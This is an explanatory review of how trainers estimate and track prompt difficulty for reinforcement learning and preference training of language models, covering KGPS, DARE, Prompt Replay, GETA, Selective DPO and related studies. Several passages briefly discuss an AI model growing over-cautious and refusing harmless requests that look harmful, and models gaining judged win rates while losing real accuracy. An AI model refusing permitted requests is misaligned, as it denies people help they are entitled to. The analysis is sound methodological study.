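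When a selected prompt gets n new rollouts, KGPS combines them with the old estimate:

R = 1 / (n p(1 − p))

K = (V + Q) / (V + Q + R)

m_new = m + K(y − m)

V_new = (1 − K)(V + Q)

Here y is the log-odds of the newly observed pass rate, and R is the variance of that measurement. KGPS calculates R from its previous estimate of p. R is one divided by the Rasch information from n rollouts, so it is smallest for a prompt with a 50% pass rate. K works like the step size in Maths Garden's Elo ratings, except that the filter recalculates it for each update.

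Suppose a prompt has an estimate of m = 0 (a 50% pass rate) with variance V = 0.5, and the latest training step adds Q = 0.1, raising the variance to 0.6. With eight rollouts, R = 1/(8 × 0.25) = 0.5, so K = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If six rollouts pass, y = log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The new estimate is 0.55 × 1.10, or about 0.60, which is a pass rate of 65%. The variance falls to 0.27.

The estimate moves only about halfway to the new result because eight rollouts are weak evidence. The 95% interval around the estimate runs from a pass rate of about 40% to 84%. If the model had changed much more, with Q = 1, K would be 0.75 and the estimate would rise to 70%.

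The calculation fails when all eight rollouts pass, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The published equations cap the pass rate used to calculate R but not the observed pass rate, so a working program must cap both.

KGPS then selects the prompts with the highest expected value of p(1 − p), averaged over the uncertainty in each estimate. A prompt with an estimated pass rate of 94% scores 0.06 if the estimate is certain and about 0.09 if its variance has grown to 4. The scores of prompts that looked too easy or too hard therefore rise the longer KGPS goes without selecting them. A little extra uncertainty raises the score only when the estimated pass rate is below about 21% or above about 79%, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to state that it always does. At 50% the score is already at its maximum, so uncertainty can only lower it.

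### What KGPS gained

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on MATH. Every method except dynamic sampling used 296,000 rollouts.

| Model | Random prompts | MoPPS | Dynamic sampling | KGPS | Rollouts for dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1 | 30.0 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 1,024,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 2,310,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 1,744,000 |
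| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 56.3 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 1,819,000 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, KGPS used 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and was 0.1 points more accurate. Training took 11.9 hours instead of 36.5. Random selection took 11.5 hours, so the filter adds very little time.

KGPS's lead of more than 7 points over MoPPS on this model is harder to interpret. When Qu and colleagues trained the same model, MoPPS came within 0.2 points of dynamic sampling. They allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, twice Zhu and colleagues' limit. Zhu and colleagues also mention that the other methods declined during training on this model, so some of KGPS's lead may come from avoiding that decline rather than from better estimates of difficulty.

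Smaller experiments on the 0.6-billion-parameter model support the design. Replacing the update-dependent drift with a constant lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 72.6, and ignoring uncertainty when selecting prompts lowered it to 72.7. These differences are small, so repeated training runs would be useful.

### Ranking prompts and predicting their pass rates

Qu and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.5 between MoPPS's predictions and the pass rates they later observed. Zhu and colleagues found that MoPPS's predictions were off by about 40 percentage points on average, compared with about 15 for KGPS. Both findings can be correct because a rank correlation measures only whether the prompts are in the right order. If a method predicted pass rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for prompts with true pass rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, its ranking would be perfect but its average error would be 50 percentage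 points. A trainer who wants prompts with pass rates near 50% needs accurate estimates of the pass rates as well as the correct order.

The 40-point error may be unusually high for MoPPS. Liu and colleagues, who were testing their own method, measured an average error of 21 points for MoPPS on the Qwen model, falling from 37 points early in training to 12 near the end. MoPPS starts with an average guess of 50% for every prompt, which is far off for the many prompts that a model nearly always passes or fails.

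KGPS's error of 15 points is about as low as this kind of test allows for prompts of middling difficulty. If a prompt's true pass rate is 50%, a prediction of 50% will still differ from the pass rate observed in eight rollouts by 14 points on average. This sampling noise is much smaller for very easy and very hard prompts, so errors from papers with different mixes of prompts are not directly comparable.

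### Reweighting old rollouts

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrects old rollouts instead of tracking the log-odds. It stores each response with its reward and its probability under the model that generated it. It then weights each response by its probability under the current model divided by the stored probability. The estimated pass rate is the total weight of the correct responses divided by the total weight of all responses.

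Suppose two of eight stored responses are correct, so the old pass rate was 25%. If the current model is three times as likely to write each correct response and half as likely to write each wrong one, the correct responses have a total weight of 6 and the wrong ones a total weight of 3. The new estimate is 6/9, or about 67%. DARE has to run the stored text through the current model to get these probabilities, but this takes much less computation than writing new responses.

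The weights become unreliable when the model has changed a lot. Raising the probability of every token by just 1% multiplies the probability of a 400-token response by about 55, which is where DARE caps the weights. One response can then dominate the estimate. To detect this, DARE calculates an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each response. In the example above it is about 4.2. If it falls below 3, DARE instead predicts the prompt's difficulty from similar prompts. In a test on 200 prompts, 89% of the estimates passed this check.

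Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of responses that the old model never wrote. If all eight stored responses are wrong, the estimated pass rate stays at zero whatever their weights. This is a serious limitation for hard prompts, which are the most likely to become useful as the model improves.

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the rival estimators' errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. When each method had to select prompts with pass rates near 50%, the actual pass rates of DARE's selections differed from 50% by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 28 for MoPPS's method, 37 for random selection, and 17 for selection with fresh rollouts.

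These differences had little effect on final accuracy. With ordinary GRPO on the selected prompts, the model scored 69.8% on MATH-500 using DARE's estimates, 69.7% using MoPPS's and 67.4% with random selection. Asking the model to judge each prompt's difficulty also gave 69.8%, although the prompts it selected were hardly closer to 50% than random ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better estimates mainly speed up training. The complete DARE method reached 72.6%, but it also adjusts the rewards and the number of rollouts to the difficulty.

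### Pooling related prompts

MoPPS and KGPS estimate each prompt's difficulty separately, and they usually sample the same prompt only a few times. In the KGPS experiments, 296,000 rollouts amounted to about 37,000 visits, or roughly five for each of the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set.

Liu and colleagues share results between prompts. They use a language model to represent each prompt as a list of numbers, link prompts whose representations are similar, and sort them into 320 groups. Prompts in a group share an estimated pass rate. New rollouts update this rate and can move a prompt to another group. If a prompt has results of its own, its estimate is the average of its past pass rate and the group's prediction.

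The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the extra computing time that each method needed.

| Method | Early in training | Near the end | Whole run | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement before training | 11.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 29.6 |
| New measurement before every step | 6.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 45.3 |
| MoPPS | 37.3 | 11.8 | 21.4 | not reported |
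| Pooling related prompts | 29.0 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 0.12 |

Pooling helps most early in training, when few prompts have any history. By the end, MoPPS was slightly more accurate on this model. The single measurement before training had a lower error over the whole run than either method, although it became less accurate during training. An outdated measurement can evidently be better than a prediction based on almost no data. On a small Llama model, pooling had the lowest error of the three, at 13.1 points.

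### When difficulty changes suddenly

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, examined how much difficulty depends on the model and the test conditions. They divided mathematics problems into three regions by whether a model failed all eight rollouts, passed all eight, or had mixed results. Changing the model moved 32.3% of the problems to a different region. The comparison excluded problems that GPT-5-nano always solved, which would probably have moved less often. Some problems would have moved even if the same model had taken the test again.

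The 32.3% figure shows the risk of using difficulty labels from another model. It does not measure ordinary drift, because two different models can differ far more than two neighbouring steps of one training run. In the full collection of about 78,000 problems, only 12.2% gave mixed results for gpt-oss-120b, so a trainer using outdated or borrowed labels could easily miss many of these useful problems.

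The limit on response length also affects measured difficulty. When Lu and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, although the model had not changed. KGPS would not account for such a shift at first, because its uncertainty grows only when the model's parameters change. A trainer who changes the response limit, the instructions or the grading program should increase the uncertainty by hand or measure the prompts again.

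### How testers keep a scale fixed

Human testing has a similar problem, which psychometricians call item parameter drift: an item's difficulty or discrimination changes over time relative to the other items. For example, a question becomes easier if it leaks, or harder if it is about a technology that has become obsolete. If every item seems easier by the same amount, the test-takers have probably improved.

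Testers separate these explanations with anchor items, which they include in both an old and a new version of a test. They need anchors because the Rasch scale has no natural zero, so adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted pass rates unchanged. Testers often set the average ability of each group to zero, which hides any difference in average ability between the groups. They use the anchors to put both sets of scores on one scale, a process called equating.

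Suppose two tests share 20 anchors, and 19 of them appear 0.3 units easier with the new group. The new group is probably 0.3 units more able, so the testers add 0.3 to all the new abilities and difficulties. If the remaining anchor appears 1.5 units easier, something has probably happened to it. Including it would raise the correction from 0.3 to 0.36, so the testers investigate it and usually stop using it as an anchor.

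### Moving all prompts with one ability

A trainer could apply the same idea by giving the model a single ability θ and each prompt a fixed difficulty b. When θ rises by 1, an estimated pass rate of 20% rises to 40%, 50% to 73%, and 90% to 96%. The trainer can update these estimates without new rollouts on any of the prompts.

This saves a lot of data. If the difficulties were already known, a batch of 256 prompts with success rates near 50%, with eight rollouts each, would measure a shared change in ability with a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.71 for a single prompt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that tracking prompts separately is a limitation of KGPS and suggest shared factors as future work.

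A single ability estimate, θ, fails when the prompts measure different traits. If a model trains mostly on algebra and improves only there, a shared θ will also raise its predicted pass rates in geometry. In safety training, the predicted change could even be in the wrong direction. Suppose a model learns to refuse harmful requests more often, and the system raises θ by 1. The system would then predict that the pass rate on harmless requests that look harmful rises from 80% to 92%. If the model has become too cautious, the actual rate might fall to 60%, and the system would train less on these prompts when the model needed more training on them.

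A more cautious design would track one ability for each group of related prompts and let each prompt drift away from its group. The Kalman filter can handle both changes in a group's ability and the drift of individual prompts. Results on one prompt would then shift the estimates for similar prompts, while repeated unexpected results on a single prompt would mainly affect its own estimate.

### Why the anchors must stay out of training

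Tracking training prompts measures only θ − b, the model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty, which rises whether the model gets better or the prompts become familiar. To tell the two apart, the trainer needs anchor prompts that the model answers but never trains on.

Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 80% on training prompts, an increase of 1.79 in log-odds, but only from 40% to 55% on the anchors, an increase of 0.61. Then about a third of the improvement has carried over to new prompts of the same kind. The rest may come from memorized answers or from methods that work only on the training prompts.

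This comparison is fair only if the trainer assigns prompts to the two sets at random before training and removes near-duplicates. Otherwise the anchors may cover different topics from the other set. The trainer should also not select anchors for their low pass rate in one small test, since many would have a higher pass rate on a second test by luck alone.

If 100 anchors have pass rates near 50% and each gets eight rollouts per check, the standard error of the change between two checks is about 0.1 in log-odds. Ten checks would take 8,000 rollouts, less than 3% of the number in a KGPS run.

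As the model improves, it will eventually pass most of the anchors every time, and they will stop providing information, so the trainer has to add harder ones. Trainers have an advantage over people who test humans, because they can give the old and new anchors to the same frozen model and compare the results. They need to do this while the model still fails some of the old anchors. In refusal training, they would also need separate anchors for harmful requests and for harmless ones that look similar, since an average over both could stay level while the model became more inclined to refuse everything.

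## Prompt Replay and GETA: reusing informative prompts or writing new ones

A trainer who finds a prompt with a pass rate near 50% can reuse it while it is still informative, or write new prompts of similar difficulty. Reuse takes little work because the trainer already knows roughly how hard the prompt is, but each repetition gives the model another chance to memorize the answer. New prompts avoid this problem, but they may test something different from the old ones.

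### How Prompt Replay reuses prompts

*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) adds a store of useful prompts to GRPO. After each training step, the system stores every prompt that the model passed between 25% and 75% of the time. It then takes up to 24 of the next batch's 32 prompts from the store, starting with those whose pass rates are closest to 50%, and draws the rest from the full dataset. It keeps no old responses. The model writes 16 new rollouts whenever a prompt is reused, and these also update the prompt's pass rate without extra computation.

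A prompt must wait 10 steps before it can be reused. The system drops it from the store after 15 reuses, or earlier if its pass rate leaves the 25–75% band, though ordinary sampling can still select it. Each batch also includes fresh prompts to keep the model from forgetting easy problems and to find hard ones it has begun to solve.

These limits still allow training to concentrate heavily on a small set of prompts. If every stored prompt returned as soon as it could, 264 prompts would fill three quarters of each batch for 165 steps. The waiting period resembles an exposure cap in a human test, except that the same model trains on every repetition, while a test item's uses are spread over many candidates.

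Baroian and Berger trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Prompt Replay wasted fewer rollouts on prompts that the model always failed, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first. On a dataset of 13,000 problems, Qwen3-8B completed about 30% more training steps in the same time. This speedup disappeared on a larger dataset because the researchers had doubled the hardware for generating rollouts, so generation was no longer the bottleneck.

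The early lead disappeared as accuracy levelled off and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary training eventually levelled off about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively. This is plausible but untested, because they ran each setup only once and did not vary the reuse limits on these models. The Llama run also had technical trouble, with one step taking 20 minutes instead of one or two.

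### Training on a single problem

The researchers varied the waiting period on another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and waits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps gave similar accuracy. They then trained it on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did at least as well as when it trained on all 13,000. They concluded that this model was unsuitable for testing prompt reuse.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, had already taken prompt reuse further with the same model. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one mathematics problem and sampled eight responses to each, for 1,024 attempts per step. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average over six benchmarks. Training on 1,209 different problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

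The model learned to solve its single training problem consistently within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. For one choice of problem, the average score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. For another, after about 1.4 million attempts, the model's responses to the training problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

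This late improvement is surprising because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is correct. Wang and colleagues also used an entropy term, which encourages varied output. Without it, test scores improved little after step 150. They suggest that the term leads the model to try new approaches while the reward keeps them correct. Memorizing an answer did not help by itself. When they changed the answer key to a wrong answer, 4, the model learned to give it, but MATH-500 accuracy reached only 57.0%. Removing the reward and keeping the entropy term gave 65.4%.

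Much of the gain came from formatting. At first, only about 60% of the model's MATH-500 responses had the answer in the box that the grader checks. Training on one problem with a reward for any boxed answer, right or wrong, raised the six-benchmark average from 17.6% to 29.2%. Rewarding only correct answers to the same problem raised it to 35.0%, so formatting could account for two thirds of the gain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points from training on one problem and 2.3 from training on 1,209.

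### Contaminated benchmarks

The model may also have been recalling answers from its original training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model in the same family, only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newly released problems from LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

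Even random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems it could not have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

Wu and colleagues studied false rewards, not repetition, so their results do not show how much of the single-problem gain was recall. Comparing the two papers suggests that some of it was not. The same 7-billion-parameter model could complete only 0.4% of problems from another benchmark, Minerva Math, after seeing 60% of the text. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on one problem raised the model's best score on Minerva Math from 11.0% to 32.7%. Better formatting may also explain part of this increase.

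*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology. This makes it even less likely that the model is learning the problem's content, and more natural to think that repetition brings out skills it already had. Single-problem training is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn something new from repetition, although it shows that heavy reuse need not damage existing skills.

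### Experiments with different numbers of repetitions

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of mathematics training fixed and varied how many different problems it contained. For example, 50,000 presentations could cover 2,000 problems 25 times each or 500 problems 100 times each. Performance on held-out problems did not get significantly worse with up to 25 repetitions, but the models clearly overfit at 100. These were Qwen2.5 models, so recall may have hidden some of the harm from repetition.

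Other kinds of training seem to tolerate less reuse of prompts. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that second and third passes through 363 agent tasks brought no improvement and eventually made performance worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes about 13 passes through a set of tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The reward on held-out tasks peaked at step 430, while the reward on training tasks kept rising.

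*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) gives about four repetitions as the commonly cited limit for pretraining, where a model learns to predict ordinary text. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may tolerate more because the model writes new responses each time, whereas pretraining repeats the same text. *Forking* (2026) found that replaying small datasets reopened a gap between training and validation performance, but it used ordinary text prediction, so the result may not apply to GRPO.

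Fresh responses also carry a risk, because the model can memorize its own mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) finds that this happens most on the hardest questions, and that models become less likely to abstain after training reinforces a false statement. Penalizing the model for moving away from the reference model barely helped.

No single number of repetitions marks the start of overexposure. Prompt Replay reuses a prompt at most 15 times, well below the 25 repetitions that did no significant harm in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But Prompt Replay can fit those 15 reuses into 165 steps, while Tan and colleagues went through a whole set of problems before repeating any. A trainer therefore needs to measure memorization directly.

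### A test for memorized items

Human testers have the same problem with leaked questions, which they call item preknowledge. They can compare a candidate's results on questions that may have leaked with results on questions that cannot have leaked. A trainer can do the same with trained and untrained prompts by adding a term, δ (delta), to the two-parameter model:

P = σ(a(θ − b) + δ)

A rise in ability θ makes every prompt easier, while each δ affects only its own prompt. Untrained prompts have a δ of zero, so the trainer can use them as anchors to estimate θ. The trainer then checks whether the model does better than this θ predicts on trained prompts with the same difficulty and discrimination. If δ rises but θ does not, the model has memorized the trained prompts.

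Suppose all the prompts have a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the model starts at θ = 0. The log-odds of a pass are 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1, so the model passes 27% of the time. The table shows three possible results of training.

| Result | Pass rate, untrained prompts | Pass rate, trained prompts | New θ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 73% | 73% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Memorization only | 27% | 73% | 0 | 2.0 |
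| Some of each | 50% | 82% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The first two results look identical on the trained prompts. In the third, the log-odds on trained prompts rise by 2.5, of which 1.0 comes from ability and 1.5 from δ.

A trainer could use this test to set a reuse limit by randomly assigning prompts to be used 0, 5, 15 or 50 times in one run. Prompts are overexposed when further repetitions raise δ but θ has stopped rising. The trainer should average δ over many prompts, because estimates from a single prompt are noisy. For one prompt in the last row of the table, the standard error of δ would be about 0.9 with eight rollouts and about 0.3 with 64, even if the other values were known exactly.

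A positive δ does not always mean that the model remembers the answer, because a method that works on only one prompt also raises δ. Better formatting helps on every prompt, so the test would count it as ability, and this would have hidden much of what happened in the single-problem experiment. The test also misses memorization from pretraining if the untrained prompts were in the pretraining data too. A trainer can avoid this by writing new comparison prompts, as Wu and colleagues did with their arithmetic problems.

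### How GETA writes its own questions

*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) presents GETA, a system that generates new questions during a test instead of reusing old ones. GETA does not train models. It estimates how far a model's responses conform to human values on social bias, ethics and toxicity. Jiang and colleagues built it because value benchmarks can leak into training data or become too easy. For example, newer versions of GPT looked less and less toxic on an old benchmark, while newer datasets still drew out much more harmful text.

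GETA uses the two-parameter model, where θ represents conformity to values. A model passes an item if its response conforms to those values. Before the test, GETA uses existing prompts and responses to fit the item response model and to train a generator, such as Llama 3 8B, that writes prompts for a requested difficulty and discrimination.

The test starts with a few seed prompts, which give a first estimate of each model's θ. GETA then uses the generator to write highly discriminating prompts with a target difficulty equal to θ. All the models in the test answer them, and GETA estimates each prompt's actual difficulty from the answers.

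Suppose a model's estimated θ is 1.2, so GETA requests prompts with b = 1.2. If one turns out to have b = 1.3, GETA uses it to update the model's score. If another has b = 2.5, it is a poor match for this model, but GETA can use it to retrain the generator. The generator then learns to write prompts beyond the range of the original data, which an ordinary adaptive test can't do because it selects from a fixed bank.

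Jiang and colleagues tested mainstream language models and report that GETA's scores agreed better with performance on unseen prompts, including out-of-distribution ones, than scores from static benchmarks or ordinary adaptive tests did. This is useful evidence because a score inflated by leaked questions should predict performance on new questions poorly. But the study compares one set of test prompts with another, so it cannot establish how a model will behave in real use.

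### What a generator may change

GETA checks how difficult its new prompts are, but not why models fail them. A generator can make a moral question harder by making the conflict subtler, but also by wording the question confusingly or choosing an issue on which thoughtful people disagree. With confusing wording, θ would partly measure reading comprehension, and with a disputed issue it would partly measure agreement with whoever wrote the marking rules. Retraining could make this worse, because the generator learns from the prompts that models failed, whatever the reason.

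The difficulty estimates are also based on few answers if the test covers only a few models. Jiang and colleagues use variational inference, which needs fewer answers than the usual statistical method but still assumes that a single trait explains the results. People should therefore read a sample of the generated prompts, and each test should include some fixed anchor prompts to help show whether the generated ones have started to measure something else.

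### Making old prompts harder

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing training prompts and adds requirements to those that have become too easy. It trains models to follow open-ended instructions, where no program can check the answer. A language model judges each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

Before each pass through the data, a second language model, the tutor, compares two of the current model's responses to each prompt. If they are equally good and neither has a meaningful weakness, the tutor adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric, leaving the original text and criteria unchanged. Unlike SEELE, whose hints make prompts easier, this method only makes them harder.

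Kim and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with an 8-billion-parameter tutor. The table gives the average of the main scores on three instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 40.2 |
| Unchanged | 42.0 |
| Requirements added to every prompt | 42.1 |
| Requirements added to a random 28% | 42.8 |
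| Requirements added where the tutor chose | 43.2 |

The tutor also changed about 28% of prompts in an average pass, so the random version is a fair comparison. The random version achieved about two thirds of the tutor's improvement over unchanged prompts. Careful selection added only 0.4 points, and some of that may be noise, because the reported margins of error cover repeated evaluation but not repeated training. Rewriting whole prompts scored 42.9, slightly less than adding to them.

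Two judge models rated more than 96% of the added requirements as preserving the prompt's intent, but one of the paper's examples is less reassuring. The original prompt asked for a friendly email to an employee whose daughter had been ill, with a reminder that company policy required a doctor's note. All the responses earned full marks, so the tutor added a requirement to name the specific policy, though the user had never given its name. A response with a blank placeholder for the name scored 100 on the original criteria, and one that told the employee to ask a supervisor scored 60. The new prompt produced the spread in scores that training needs, but partly by testing how the model handles missing information.

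In refusal training, an added requirement could change which response is correct. Asking about the history of a poison is harmless, but also asking for a lethal dose may not be. A tutor that added this request but kept the old criteria would then reward the model for giving a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues tested only instruction following, so their figures for preserved intent do not show how often this would happen.

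## Selective DPO: leaving out preference pairs that are too hard

Most of the methods so far measure difficulty by how often a model's answers earn a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no such rate, because a preference pair contains a preferred response but no right answer. Here, a pair is difficult if a model struggles to learn the preference. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that the most difficult pairs make DPO worse and that trainers should leave them out. The DPO loss instead gives these pairs the most weight.

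### Difficulty without a right answer

Gao and colleagues define a pair's learned step as the training step after which DPO's implicit reward for the preferred response stays more than 0.4 above that for the rejected one. At a margin of 0.4, the model gives the labelled preference a 60% probability. They calculate learned steps only for pairs outside the training data, since a training pair could look easy just because it came up early.

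They did this for 300 test pairs in 40 training runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten subsets of the training data. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the order of the pairs was similar across runs and models. The Rasch model assumes this kind of stability, with items in the same order of difficulty for every test-taker.

Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore use validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair that the model did not train on:

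validation loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives both responses the same reward. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. In each of the four models, average validation loss and average learned step were correlated at about 0.93.

### How Selective DPO chooses its pairs

Selective DPO splits the dataset into two random halves and trains a separate copy of the starting model on each. It repeats this with two more random splits, which gives six reference models. Each pair is absent from the training data of three of these models, and the method averages those three models' losses on it. It then ranks the pairs by this average, discards those with the highest loss, and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the rest, from easy to hard.

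The trainer has to choose how much of the data to keep. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback-binarized, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs built from GPT-4's ratings of other models' responses. Training six models on half the data each equals three full passes through the dataset, and training the final model on the kept half adds half a pass. The whole procedure therefore needs about three and a half times as much training as one ordinary pass of DPO.

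### What happened when training reached the hard pairs

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. They then used a reward model called ArmoRM to compare the trained models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

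With the sorted data, performance fell once training reached the hardest pairs, for all four models and both datasets. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order of the others.

The table shows the final results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. Arena-Hard is a second set of prompts, chosen to be difficult.

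| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO with suspect labels flipped | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
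| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The paper reports a gain over DPO of 9–16 percentage points in ordinary win rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses, and correcting for length reduces the gain to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. They also chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which probably inflates the gain on that benchmark a little. The Arena-Hard gains of 6.6 and 8.2 points are better evidence because they didn't use that benchmark to choose the cut-off.

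All of these scores measure helpfulness as judged by another model. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say the Selective DPO score was low because the filter had removed many mathematics pairs and because the model often put correct answers in a conversational form that the grader did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower on GSM8K with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

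A model's judged helpfulness can also rise while its general ability falls. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models on their own fresh responses, labeled by an automatic judge. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Selective DPO did not cause so large a drop, but its win rates alone could not have ruled one out.

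### Bad labels or limited capacity?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity, after testing three other explanations on Mistral-7B with the Argilla data. If the hard pairs were mislabeled, swapping the preferred and rejected responses should help, but doing so in the hardest 40% of pairs did not stop the decline. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help either, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs when the data changed. Raising or lowering the learning rate also made no difference.

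The label test shows only that most of the labels on the hardest pairs were probably right. If 30% were wrong, swapping every label would make the other 70% wrong. The flipping method in the table is a better test because it changes only the labels that conflict with ArmoRM's scores. It raised win rates by less than a point, but ArmoRM makes mistakes too.

Examples from the paper suggest that bad labels play a part. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is full of giggling and baby talk. Pairs around the 60% mark have correct labels but require skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. In one of the three hardest pairs, the task is to decide whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a given text. The response labelled as better is a gushing paragraph that begins "Oh my gosh!", and the rejected one is the plain answer "Yes." Gao and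 colleagues describe the hardest examples as "likely mislabeled", or as unusual or conceptually complex. Performance also dropped more on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

Their main evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. They trained each model ten times on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to its win rate during training. The curve peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. The larger models could evidently use more of the data, as the explanation predicts.

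But bad labels could produce the same pattern. A larger model may be better at recognizing which response is better, so its ranking would put more of the mislabelled pairs at the very end. The best cut-off would then come later even if all the pairs after it were mislabelled. Capacity explains the arithmetic and translation pairs well but the World Cup pair poorly, because a more capable model should disagree more confidently with that pair's incorrect label.

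Test designers can spot a question with a faulty answer key by its negative discrimination, meaning that strong candidates fail it more often than weak ones. A trainer could similarly compare several models on the same preference pairs. A pair is probably just hard if larger models agree with its label more often than smaller ones, but if they agree less often, someone should check the label.

### Hard prompts and similar responses

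A pair can be hard because the prompt is complex or because the two responses are hard to tell apart. A request for a difficult proof makes an easy pair if one response is a proof and the other is nonsense. A request for gift ideas is simple, but choosing between two sensible lists may be almost arbitrary. Validation loss combines these two kinds of difficulty in one number.

*2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) measures prompt complexity and distinguishability separately. For prompt complexity, a reference model writes ten responses, and a second language model scores how unpredictable each response is. Li and Zhang treat prompts whose scores vary more as more complex. This measure is rough, since an easy request for a poem can also produce very varied text. Distinguishability is the difference between the quality scores that a judge gives the two responses in a pair. Li and Zhang divide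 each measure into thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells, and train on the cells one after another.

The best order increases both kinds of difficulty together. After training in this order on about 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr scored 7.71 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks. It scored 7.45 with pairs ordered by distinguishability alone, 7.25 with pairs ordered by prompt complexity alone, and 6.91 with the same pairs in random order. On prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the model trained in the best order gave a safer response than its starting version 72.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the distinguishability order and 59.4% for DPO.

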